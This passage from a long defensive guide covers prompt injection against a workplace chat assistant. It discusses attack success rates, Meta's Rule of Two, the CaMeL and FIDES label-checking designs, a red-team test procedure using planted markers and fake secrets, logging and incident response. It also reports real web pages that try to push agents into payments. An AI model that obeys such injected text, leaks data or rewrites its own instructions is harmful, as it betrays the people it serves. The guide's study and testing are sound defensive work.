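| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, most likely because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in 5 out of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95. The average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, from which the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. But after 200 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the 5 vulnerable ones and failed in the rest, so the actual average is about 5%.

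In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 in each. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. An assistant that resembles one of the other 24 is therefore safer than the formula based on the average rate implies. But the owner of a new assistant doesn't know which group it belongs to, and for an assistant in the weak group, the formula greatly underestimates the risk.

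An attacker who learns from failures also does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises with each attempt. The attacker can also reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So after a first success, the next attempt has a chance of about one in two or better, rather than one in 200.

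Defenders can lower the attacker's chance of success. If somebody notices the tenth strange ticket and blocks its author, the attacker never reaches the two-hundredth. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly a small rate can add up than for predicting a particular company's risk.

### Lower risk or a failing grade

Developers regard these improvements as one layer of protection among several. Google combines training, classifiers and limits in the surrounding software to make attacks harder, more resource-intensive and easier to spot. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk, not a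 solved problem.

Willison objects to judging security by such percentages. In his essay on the lethal trifecta, he wrote that catching 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security. An attacker looks for one of the 5% that get through rather than picking attacks at random. Developers have a complete fix for SQL injection but not for prompt injection.

The disagreement is partly about how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 139 of them for an even chance of success when each succeeds 0.5% of the time, and 347 when each succeeds 0.2% of the time. That improvement is real protection if each attempt needs a new account or risks discovery, because the attacker may well give up before the 347th. But if attempts go through a free web form that nobody checks, the attacker can script them and only has to run the script a little longer.

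When layers of defense share a weakness, they block fewer attacks together than you would calculate from their separate miss rates. If a model and a filter each missed 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% would get past both. But text that looks like an ordinary work request may get past both for the same reason, and if they miss all the same attacks, the combined miss rate stays at 5%. Developers can measure the combined rate only by testing attacks against the whole product.

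Willison's argument is stronger for actions that are hard to undo. The invented company could reasonably rely on a resistant model when the assistant proposes a code change, because a mistake would waste some of a colleague's time and another check still follows. But an injection that gets the assistant to deploy software could take the website down, and no published attack success rate is low enough to make that risk acceptable when strangers can keep trying. The company therefore needs a limit on deployment that holds even when the model has followed an injected instruction.

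## Limiting what injected text can cause

An owner who expects the model to sometimes obey an attacker can limit the harm in advance. The easiest way is to remove some of the assistant's permissions. It takes more work to set the assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, and still more to record where every value came from and check that record before each action. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker can't get past them just by finding better wording.

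### Taking permissions away

A company can use one assistant to read outsiders' text and another to act. At the invented company, the first would read threads, tickets and error reports and answer questions, but would have no tool that changes anything. The second could deploy software, but would read nothing from the channel and would accept only a version number from a named release manager. A short script would do this second job more safely than a language model.

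The split fails if the reading assistant can send free text to the acting one. ServiceNow's agents were separated this way, and the ticket agent still got the other agent to copy a confidential record. The company should allow the two to exchange only values that software can check, such as a ticket number.

Credentials need limits too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An owner can therefore choose credentials that permit little beyond the authorised actions. The invented assistant would get a credential that can open code changes in one repository but can't merge them or edit the build settings. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

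Short-lived credentials limit the damage from injected text less than narrowly scoped ones do. A credential that expires after 15 minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but injected text takes effect while the assistant is working and the credential is still valid.

The assistant should also be unable to change its own settings. CurXecute worked because Cursor's agent could add an entry to the file that listed its tools, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own operating instructions. An owner can keep the system prompt, tool list, sender allowlist and approval rules where the assistant's account has no write access, and edit them from a separate administrator's account. Memory is harder to lock because a useful assistant constantly saves notes. A note taken from a guest's message should at least list the guest as its author, so that the text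 gains no authority when it moves from the channel into memory.

Agents that can run commands need an isolated environment. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials inside. Willison endorsed this in August 2026, after a case in which Claude Code's automatic check allowed a malware process to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. A reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the website, but a sandbox limits the damage in both kinds of case.

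### Meta's "Agents Rule of Two"

An owner who can't decide which permission to remove can start from a rule that Meta published in October 2025. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

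An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or under some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

The invented assistant has all three properties. It reads tickets from strangers, can access customer records and the live website, and can deploy, open code changes and post to the channel. Its posts count as external communication because the supplier's staff read the channel.

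| Property removed | What the company would change | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Admit only text that employees wrote | Error reports and tickets, which are what the channel is for |
| B | Have the assistant work on a test copy with made-up customers | Any help with real orders or the company's own code |
| C | Have it answer the requester privately and leave changes to people | Automatic code changes and shared summaries |

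Removing B is more restrictive than it seems, because Meta's diagram counts source code as sensitive. Removing C looks best for work on tickets and error reports. Since the rule applies to a session, the company could then start a new session with an empty context. There, an employee would type a request for a code change, and the assistant would read only employees' text. This works only if no notes from the ticket session carry over.

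Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent may browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate when it gains that access. It may not switch back, because it could then send out what it had just read.

Willison liked the rule because it covers changes of state, which his own "lethal trifecta" leaves out. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data, for instance by closing every open ticket. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B may write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter". Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

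Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the owner must still decide which systems matter, and that decision is most of the work of applying the rule. Even a ticket queue with nothing confidential in it matters if a stranger can use the assistant to empty it. B then includes nearly everything worth changing, and the rule comes close to keeping outsiders' text away from any unsupervised agent that can change something the owner cares about. The rule also excludes false answers as a lesser consequence of injection, which understates the risk in a channel where people act on what the assistant tells them.

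### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Some tasks require an assistant to read outsiders' text and use a powerful tool. A developer can still prevent that text from determining which tool the assistant uses. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern (he called it "Dual LLM"), which does this with two models and an ordinary program between them.

The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can request tool calls, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't act on instructions hidden there. When it extracts something, such as an email address, the program stores the result under a name. The privileged model can then request that a report be sent to "address 1" without seeing the address, and the program fills in the real value when it makes the call.

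*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this and five other patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies the patterns to the invented channel.

| Pattern | Example in the invented deployment | What injected text can still do |
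|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | An employee asks for the link to the latest code change | Nothing, unless it gets into the request |
| Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading and can't add any | Read the thread, then post a summary | Change the summary |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each item and gives a restricted answer | Answer yes or no for each ticket on whether it concerns payments, then count | Falsify the answer for its own ticket |
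| Dual model: the planner handles extracted values by name only | Extract an order number from a ticket and put it in a code change | Supply a false number |
| Code then execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Read an error report, extract the fault, open a code change | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation: the software deletes the request once the model has turned it into a query | Turn a guest's question into a search, then answer without the guest's wording | Influence the search |

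Even a short list of harmless-looking tools can be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has committed to only finding and moving files. Injected text could still make it find confidential files and copy them to a public network drive. The plan should therefore also fix destinations, such as the repository, channel or recipient.

The drawback is that the model must know what to do before it reads anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be a minor limitation for an email assistant, because its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Chat seems to be harder. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose its next step. In the Slack setting, 9 of the 21 tasks (42.9%) required this, compared with 5% in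 the office setting.

### How CaMeL checks each value

A fixed plan prevents injected text from changing which tool the assistant uses, but the text can still change the values passed to that tool. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, was designed to protect those values too. It adds provenance labels to the dual-model pattern. Each label records where a piece of data came from, and software checks the label before the assistant acts.

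Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a small example that suits a chat channel. A user wants the assistant to find Bob's email address in a channel and tell him that a meeting is at three o'clock. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program has three lines: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
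2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the channel's messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Bob's address carries the channel's messages as its source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the values and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

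Suppose an outsider falsely posts that Bob's address has changed. The quarantined model may well return the false address. A plain dual-model assistant would send the message there, because the post changed only the address and left the assistant's plan intact. CaMeL can refuse because the address came from text that anyone in the channel could have written.

It would also refuse if the address were really Bob's, because the policy checks where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The developer can avoid this by having the program look Bob up in the staff directory, which outsiders can't edit.

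CaMeL checks each tool call by the origin of its data, which gives finer control than a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injection can still send private data in a plausible message. The paper therefore treats CaMeL and sandboxing as complements.

Most of CaMeL's protection seems to come from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo. With the policies off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. CaMeL blocked every attack when the policies were on, but it completed a far smaller share of tasks.

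CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, a document told the agent to make a payment, a case CaMeL's developers had excluded from the threats it was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching test counted the quotation as a success for the attacker.

### FIDES and the cost of checking labels

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) uses similar labels, but its model plans one step at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores it under a name and shows the model only that name. Trusted parts of the same result, such as a system-generated date, stay visible.

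The labels can be sets of people. If software combines two texts *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result, while anyone who could have written either may have influenced it:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

When labeled data is combined, the set of readers can only shrink and the set of writers can only grow. Two policies use these labels. One allows a consequential call only if everything that led to it is trusted. The other lets data out only if everyone at the destination may read it.

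When the model needs information about text hidden from it, it can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Allowing only yes or no limits the answer to one bit, so it can't carry a whole injection as an unrestricted answer could. An owner might accept that much outside influence over whether the assistant creates a calendar entry, but probably not over whether it deploys software.

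Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the attacks they judged to have really succeeded and the share of Slack tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks, all four settings | Successful attacks, Slack | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 60 | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 13 | 63.8% |
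| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 0 | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent with label checks becomes nearly useless in Slack because the first untrusted message it reads taints everything it does afterwards. FIDES recovers part of the loss by hiding untrusted text, but it still completes only about half as many Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. Costa and colleagues report an 8% improvement over the ordinary agent with the same checks.

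Better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without label checks came within 6.3% of the unprotected agent, since o1 handled the hidden values more reliably. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might lose less. Some losses will remain because the policy is supposed to refuse certain tasks.

The zeros also depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled fields and counted attacks. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels were correct by construction. An owner has to label fields without knowing where an attack will come from, and an attacker can get in through one field wrongly marked as trusted. Costa and colleagues also discounted cases in which the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message with no link and no confidential content, though a company might count a false message to a colleague as harm.

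These tests used a fixed attack. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter, but it matters less here because rewording an injection doesn't change its label. An adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label, a loose policy or an indirect leak. FIDES doesn't stop an observer from learning something by seeing which calls the agent makes. For example, if an assistant posts a message only when a customer has an unpaid bill, the post reveals the unpaid bill whatever its contents.

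### Work since CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL applies its policies as the program reaches each call, so it can detect a violation late. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that forbids cutting a computer off from the network without approval. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the end of a long and costly analysis.

Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It maps every order in which the steps could happen, then uses a model checker, software that searches all those paths, to look for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. An owner could use this to require approval before any deployment. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular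 file, still can't be checked until the program runs.

When assistants work in teams, a label is useful only if it stays with the text as it passes from one agent to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends AgentDojo to groups of agents and compares agents without CaMeL, agents that run CaMeL individually, and a version of CaMeL built for the whole group.

*The LLMbda Calculus* makes the strongest claim about task completion, reporting that a system called RANDORI achieves near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If other researchers can reproduce that result, the main objection to label checks would be much weaker. So far, the public evidence for these designs comes mainly from research code in simulated workspaces, where nobody edits messages, changes the subject or complains when the assistant refuses a request.

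### One request through the label checks

Suppose a thread in the hypothetical deployment contains several employees' discussion of a fault, along with a message from a supplier guest asking the assistant to look up customer records and post them. An employee then writes "summarize this thread and open a code change".

When the plan is fixed in advance, the privileged model receives only the employee's sentence. It writes a program that reads the thread, has a quarantined model write a summary and a code change, opens the change in the ordering software's repository, and posts the summary. No line of the program queries customer records, so the guest's request never becomes a tool call.

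If the assistant's model instead reads the thread before deciding what to do, it may request the query, and the label check then has to block that request.

| Call | Whose text influenced the choice of call | Whose text influenced its contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a code change | The requester, under a fixed plan | Everyone in the thread | Allowed, because a colleague reviews the change |
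| Post the summary | The requester, under a fixed plan | Everyone in the thread | Allowed if it passes the check on links |
| Query customer records | Everyone in the thread, including the guest | Everyone in the thread, including the guest | Blocked |

An ordinary permission check would also block the query here, since employees can't query customer records. The label check makes a difference when the requester can, as when the manager responsible for customer data asks for the summary. The permission check would then pass, but the label check would still block the query because the label lists the guest and several employees, none of whom may query customer records.

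The same rule would block the code change if the model chose it after reading the thread, because the guest may not open code changes either. If the plan is fixed before the model reads the thread, the company can treat the decision to open a change as the employee's own, while the contents of the change are still labeled with everyone's names.

The reader labels also stop the program from pasting the code change into the channel, where guests would see it, a call that perhaps nobody thought to forbid. The quarantined model wrote the change from the thread, which employees and guests may read, and from the company's source code, which only employees may read. Only employees may therefore read the change, but the program can still send it to the code host.

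The guest can still do harm without breaking any rule. They could claim that the supplier's system rejects orders unless the website stops checking addresses, and the quarantined model might then write a change that removes the check. The summary might also present the claim as something the thread agreed on, or leave out a complaint about the supplier. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FIDES, where one malicious email among several could result in an empty summary.

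The company can reduce this harm by having the quarantined model write the code change from employees' messages alone, but this excludes the guest's technical knowledge, which may be why the guest is in the channel. The company could also restrict the change to files that the employee named. If the company's build system automatically runs every proposed change, the injected code may run before the reviewer opens the change, so the build system should hold no credentials for the live website.

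The posted summary has to keep its label, which the program can store with the message's identifier. Otherwise the assistant may read its own summary the next day and treat the guest's claim as trusted text.

### When another person's message is the instruction

People in a chat often write requests like "do what Ana proposed above". All the designs so far treat the request as the instruction and everything else as data, but here the instruction is in Ana's message. A privileged model that sees only the request can't make a plan, and if it reads Ana's message to make one, her text determines which tools it calls.

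Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks pose a similar problem because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, since reading the file makes the context untrusted. When *The LLMbda Calculus* ran CaMeL without policies, CaMeL's model worked around the difficulty by writing a loop with a branch for each tool. The file's contents determined which branch ran, so an attacker who controlled the file controlled the tools. Four independently built systems fail on much the same cases, which *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets as a limit of the whole approach.

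Later designs mostly keep the trust assumption that causes the problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats the user, the planning model and the software behind the tools as trusted, as CaMeL and FIDES do. If the user tells the assistant to obey a colleague, that colleague fits none of these roles.

The requester has authorised something by writing that sentence, but it is hard to tell how much. The program could refuse and ask the requester to restate the request in their own words. That is easy to build, but people will copy and paste Ana's message instead, which gives her text, and anything hidden in it, the requester's authority.

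A safer design lets the requester adopt one particular message. The program finds the message by Ana's account ID and the message ID, shows its exact words without previews or attached files, and asks whether this is the proposal the requester meant. If the requester agrees, those words count as part of the request for this task only. The adoption should lapse if Ana edits the message. If she quoted a customer's ticket, the quotation should stay labeled as the customer's, because the requester may not have noticed that the customer wrote that part.

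If the message is vague, the requester can approve the resulting action instead of adopting the message. A quarantined model turns Ana's proposal into one tool call from a fixed list, and the program shows the requester the call's exact values. This catches misunderstandings that adopting the message would miss, but it also adds a prompt that people may approve out of habit.

Some requests need no question at all. Let *W* be the set of people whose text influenced a call, and *P* the set of people who may take that action with their own accounts. The program can proceed without asking if

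*W* ⊆ *P*

that is, if everyone who influenced the call could have done the same thing without the assistant. If Ana is an employee of the invented company, she and the requester may both open code changes, so the assistant can go ahead. If she is a supplier guest, the program has to ask. The rule prevents Ana from gaining a permission through the assistant, but it doesn't show that she still stands by her proposal, which she may have withdrawn three messages later.

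An owner can also delegate in advance. During a fault, the company might let the engineer on duty direct code changes in one thread until someone marks the fault as fixed. This avoids many approval prompts when several people are working under pressure, but anyone who takes over that engineer's account gets the same power.

At the invented company, the subset rule would be enough for code changes that employees propose to one another, because a colleague reviews each one. If a guest proposed a change, an employee would have to adopt the message and approve the exact change. The program would not deploy or query customer records in response to any such message, because neither Ana nor the employee is allowed to do either.

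## Testing, monitoring and responding to a failure

Label checks and fixed plans protect a company only if they cover every route into the assistant, and they may not cover a recently added bot. An owner can check for gaps by planting harmless instructions in a test workspace and recording how far each one gets.

### Setting up the test

The tester needs a workspace they own, because in a live channel a colleague might act on the text planted for the test, or the assistant might save it in memory and repeat it weeks later. The tester also needs a copy of the assistant with its usual settings and an account for each kind of member. All the data should be made up, and any tool that deploys software should point at a test website.

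For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts on Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram and Gmail, and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Real accounts let them check whether an email had been sent or a payment had gone through, which a simulation can get wrong.

For the invented deployment, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose a harmless goal for each tool. For the code tool, it might be to open a change that adds a made-up word to an empty test file.
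2. Write an instruction for that goal and include a random marker that appears in no other trial. Plant it through every class of author and every carrier: a guest's message, the address field on the website, a ticket, a code comment, a calendar invitation, an uploaded file, the channel topic, and the description of a web page the tester controls.
3. Put fake secrets where the assistant can read them but the author of the planted text can't, such as a made-up customer record or an API key that opens nothing.
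4. Run a web server that logs every request. For trials that test exfiltration, the goal is to get a fake secret into a link to this server, with a different address for each trial.
5. From an employee's test account, make an ordinary request that should bring the planted text into the model's context.
6. Make the same request again without the planted text.

The last step guards against blaming an injection for the assistant's own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues likewise counted an attack as successful only if the planted text affected the agent's actions and the attacker achieved their goal. The tester should also make a related request the next day, in a new session and a different channel, to see whether the marker is still in memory.

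### What each stage shows

For each trial, the tester separately records whether the model received the text, whether it requested the tool call, whether software executed the call, and whether data reached someone who shouldn't have it.

| How far the trial got | What probably stopped it | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model never received the text | A sender check or a filter on incoming content | The search missed the text, or a link preview arrived too late |
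| The model received the text but requested no call | The model's resistance to injections | The model didn't have that tool in this session |
| The model requested the call, but nothing executed it | A permission check, a label check or an approver | The tool was broken or its credential had expired |
| Software executed the call, but no data left | The check on outgoing links, or previews being off | The call had nothing private to send |
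| The fake secret reached the tester's server | Nothing | A person clicked the link, so previews may still be off |

Checking the first stage requires the exact input that the program sent to the model. If a product doesn't show that input, the made-up-word test suggested earlier for link previews works for any carrier. A correct answer proves that the text reached the model, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it didn't.

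In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) followed a unique token through similar stages. The planted text reached the model in every run, so all the differences in outcome arose later, which a single success rate would not have shown. Wang attributes the resilience of multi-agent systems partly to their design, such as where in the chain an agent can write, and not only to the choice of model.

Looking at the stages can change the diagnosis. In LivePI, group-chat attacks succeeded 100% of the time against all five models, even when they came from an account that had no permission to message the bot directly. Zhao and colleagues inspected the program and found that OpenClaw gave group members' messages to the model in the role reserved for the user, while tool results had their own role. Replacing the model would probably not have helped much, because the program was presenting a stranger's words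 as the user's request.

Separate records also help when an assistant obeys only part of an injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, scored each run with both fixed rules and a language model judge, and most disagreements between the two came from runs in which the agent had followed part of the injection. If an assistant requests the right tool with the wrong file name, a tester using a yes-or-no score has to count the run as either a success or a failure. With four columns, the tester can record that the model followed the attacker's instructions but the attack failed for another reason.

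### How many trials to run

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the success rate *p* is zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* independent trials would fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

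If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If one succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. In LivePI, four of the five models resisted all 50 attacks planted in a public web document, but the true rate for each of them could still be nearly 6%.

The trials must also be independent, and repeats of the same text often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 10 injections and runs each 30 times. If each wording either always works or never does, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 10, and the upper bound is 26%. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests keeping the attacker's goal fixed while changing how the text expresses it. The versions should share few words, because a filter that matches phrases can catch one version and miss another with the same structure.

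The bound also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test. If the company spreads 300 trials evenly over its eight classes of author, each class gets about 37. If no attack from a class succeeds, the true success rate for that class could still be as high as about 8%. It makes sense to run more trials on the routes that strangers can use freely and on the tools that can do the most damage.

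A safeguard late in the chain gets less testing than the total number of trials suggests. Suppose the invented company runs 300 trials with support tickets. The model requests a query of customer records in 12 of them, and the permission check blocks all 12. Although the whole system passed 300 trials, only 12 of them tested the check, so by the same calculation it could still fail up to 22% of the time. The tester can send forbidden calls directly to the check, without the model. Ordinary software usually returns the same result for the same call, so it's better to try every combination of tool, author and destination than to repeat one call hundreds of times.

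The tester should also run harmless tasks, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass all these tests. LivePI's defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work, though its rules didn't cover many of the tools involved.

### Attackers who adapt, and when to test again

The 3/*n* bound is of little use against an attacker who learns from failure, because it assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, and a determined attacker looks for one that doesn't. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes an automated tool that searches for injections an agent would follow. With the strongest of three filters switched on, a simpler search exposed none of the hidden instructions, but PI-Hunter exposed about 19% of them. An owner who ran only the simpler search would have thought the filter was perfect. LivePI's defence also stopped every attack in its own test, but Zhao and colleagues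 warn that they designed its rules for those attacks.

A company therefore needs a second kind of test, in which a skilled person reads the log after each attempt and uses it to plan the next. The useful result is a statement of the effort and outcome, such as "two people tried for three days and got the model to request a query but not to run it". Converting that into a percentage would overstate what the test shows.

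Four kinds of change call for another round:

- A new model may follow text that the old one ignored, so the company should repeat the full set.
- A new tool needs a trial from every class of author who can reach it.
- A new bot needs its own markers, one in each field that an outsider can fill in.
- A change in the chat service's defaults can bring in new authors or turn previews back on. This is the easiest change to miss because nobody at the company made it.

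Vendors can change a hosted product without notice, so the company could also run a short monthly check that sends one marker through each carrier and records only whether the model received it. Every later test should include all attacks that have ever worked.

### What to log

A test produces nearly the same records that an investigator needs after an attack. In its *Resources Library*, the security foundation OWASP describes an Agent Control Standard that requires agents to be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable". For a chat assistant, that means a person can trace an action back to the text that triggered it. The program can give each task a number and attach it to every entry below.

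| What to record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Message identifier, author's account identifier, channel and event type | Who started the task, and whether they did it with a message, an edit or a button |
| The exact text of each item in the context, with its origin and author | What the model read, even if someone has since edited or deleted the original |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tool list | Whether a recent change made the attack possible |
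| The values in each tool call, as requested and as executed | What the model wanted and what the software did |
| The result of each check, and for approvals the prompt, the approver and the time | Which safeguard let the action through |
| Links and images in each post, the preview settings, and any preview that appeared | Whether the chat service may have sent data out |

Preview requests are hard to log because they come from the chat service's servers and so never appear in the company's own network records. The program can save every address it posts and reread the message a minute later to check for a preview. A missing preview doesn't prove that there was no request, since a page can receive the data and return nothing to display.

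These logs contain private messages, so only a few people should be able to read them, and the assistant should have no access. They also contain the attacker's text, so an investigator who pastes a log into another assistant with tools may trigger the injection again. The company also has to choose how long to keep the logs. If the assistant's memory lasts for a year and the logs for 30 days, a planted note can remain in memory for months after the record of who wrote it is deleted.

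Suppose a code change appears in the invented company's repository and nobody remembers asking for it. The code host shows that the assistant's account made the change, and when. The program's log links the change to a task that began when an employee asked for help with an error report. The only item in the task's context that names the edited file is a delivery address that a customer typed, so the address is the likely cause.

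Often the match is less clear, because the log shows everything the model read but not which item led to the action. An investigator can then replay the task in the test workspace, removing one item at a time. Each version needs several runs because the model's behavior varies. If the assistant requests the change in 8 of 10 runs with the address and in none of 10 without it, that's good evidence that the address led to the request.

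### Weak and strong signs of an attack

The assistant's own account of what happened is weak evidence, as Slack AI's incomplete citations showed. The lack of a warning from the model is also weak evidence that no one attempted an injection. *INFUSE* includes a run in which the agent explicitly identified an injection and rejected it, but such refusals were rare, so a company that counts them will miss most attempts.

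Alerts for suspicious phrases can produce many false alarms. When Google searched public web pages for common injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

Watching what the assistant does is more informative. A tool call whose destination appears only in an outsider's text is worth investigating, as is a sudden run of blocked calls. The company can also leave a few fake API keys where only the assistant would normally find them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign that something has leaked, although it doesn't show how.

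### Responding in order

When a sign looks serious, the order of the response matters, because some steps destroy what later ones need.

1. **Stop the assistant.** Turn it off for the whole workspace, not just the channel where the problem appeared, because the same text may reach it elsewhere. The owner should try the switch before an emergency. PromptArmor lists three independent ways to block Microsoft's Copilot Cowork: through the agent's own setting, the setting for the company that supplies its model, or enrolment in the preview programme. A change to the enrolment setting may take three hours to apply. Using all three also means that someone who later re-enables one doesn't accidentally restart the assistant.
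2. **Revoke its credentials.** This works even if the off switch is slow, and it stops a thief who has copied a token. The company should also replace any secret the assistant could have read, and cancel download links that work without a login.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Export the program's log, the connected services' logs and the original messages with their identifiers. Temporary machines may delete their files when a session ends, so someone should copy those first if they still exist.
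4. **Remove the planted text.** Deleting the message isn't enough. Copies may remain in search indexes, the assistant's memory, summaries, and files that it treats as instructions. In Copilot Cowork, according to PromptArmor, anyone who can write to a user's OneDrive storage can plant a skill that affects every later session.
5. **Check scheduled tasks.** Look for jobs that the assistant created or changed, including those in other services, which may run under credentials that nobody has revoked. Delete the suspicious ones and have a person confirm the rest.
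6. **Notify those affected.** This includes people whose data may have leaked, colleagues who may have acted on a false message, and the other company if the channel is shared. Legal deadlines may require the first notices before the investigation is complete.

The fourth step is usually the hardest. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a worm in an email archive that takes effect again whenever an assistant summarises old messages. A search for the attacker's exact words will miss a summary that paraphrases them. If the program has kept provenance labels, it can list every note derived from the planted message. Otherwise the safest course is to restore the memory from a copy made before the message arrived, which also loses every useful note added since then.

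Before restarting the assistant, the owner should send a harmless marker through the route the attacker used. It is sensible to restart with read-only tools and add the others after that test passes.

### Attacks outside research

Nearly all the attacks known in detail come from researchers, but reports from 2026 show that other people are attempting attacks too. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software looked for typical injection phrases, Gemini classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results.

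Google found many pranks, instructions meant to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so this could mean dozens of pages or thousands.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes one page that contained a complete PayPal transaction for any agent that could make payments, and another that tried to direct money to a donation link. Some of the same instructions appeared on several sites, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI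 Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found hidden text on websites meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

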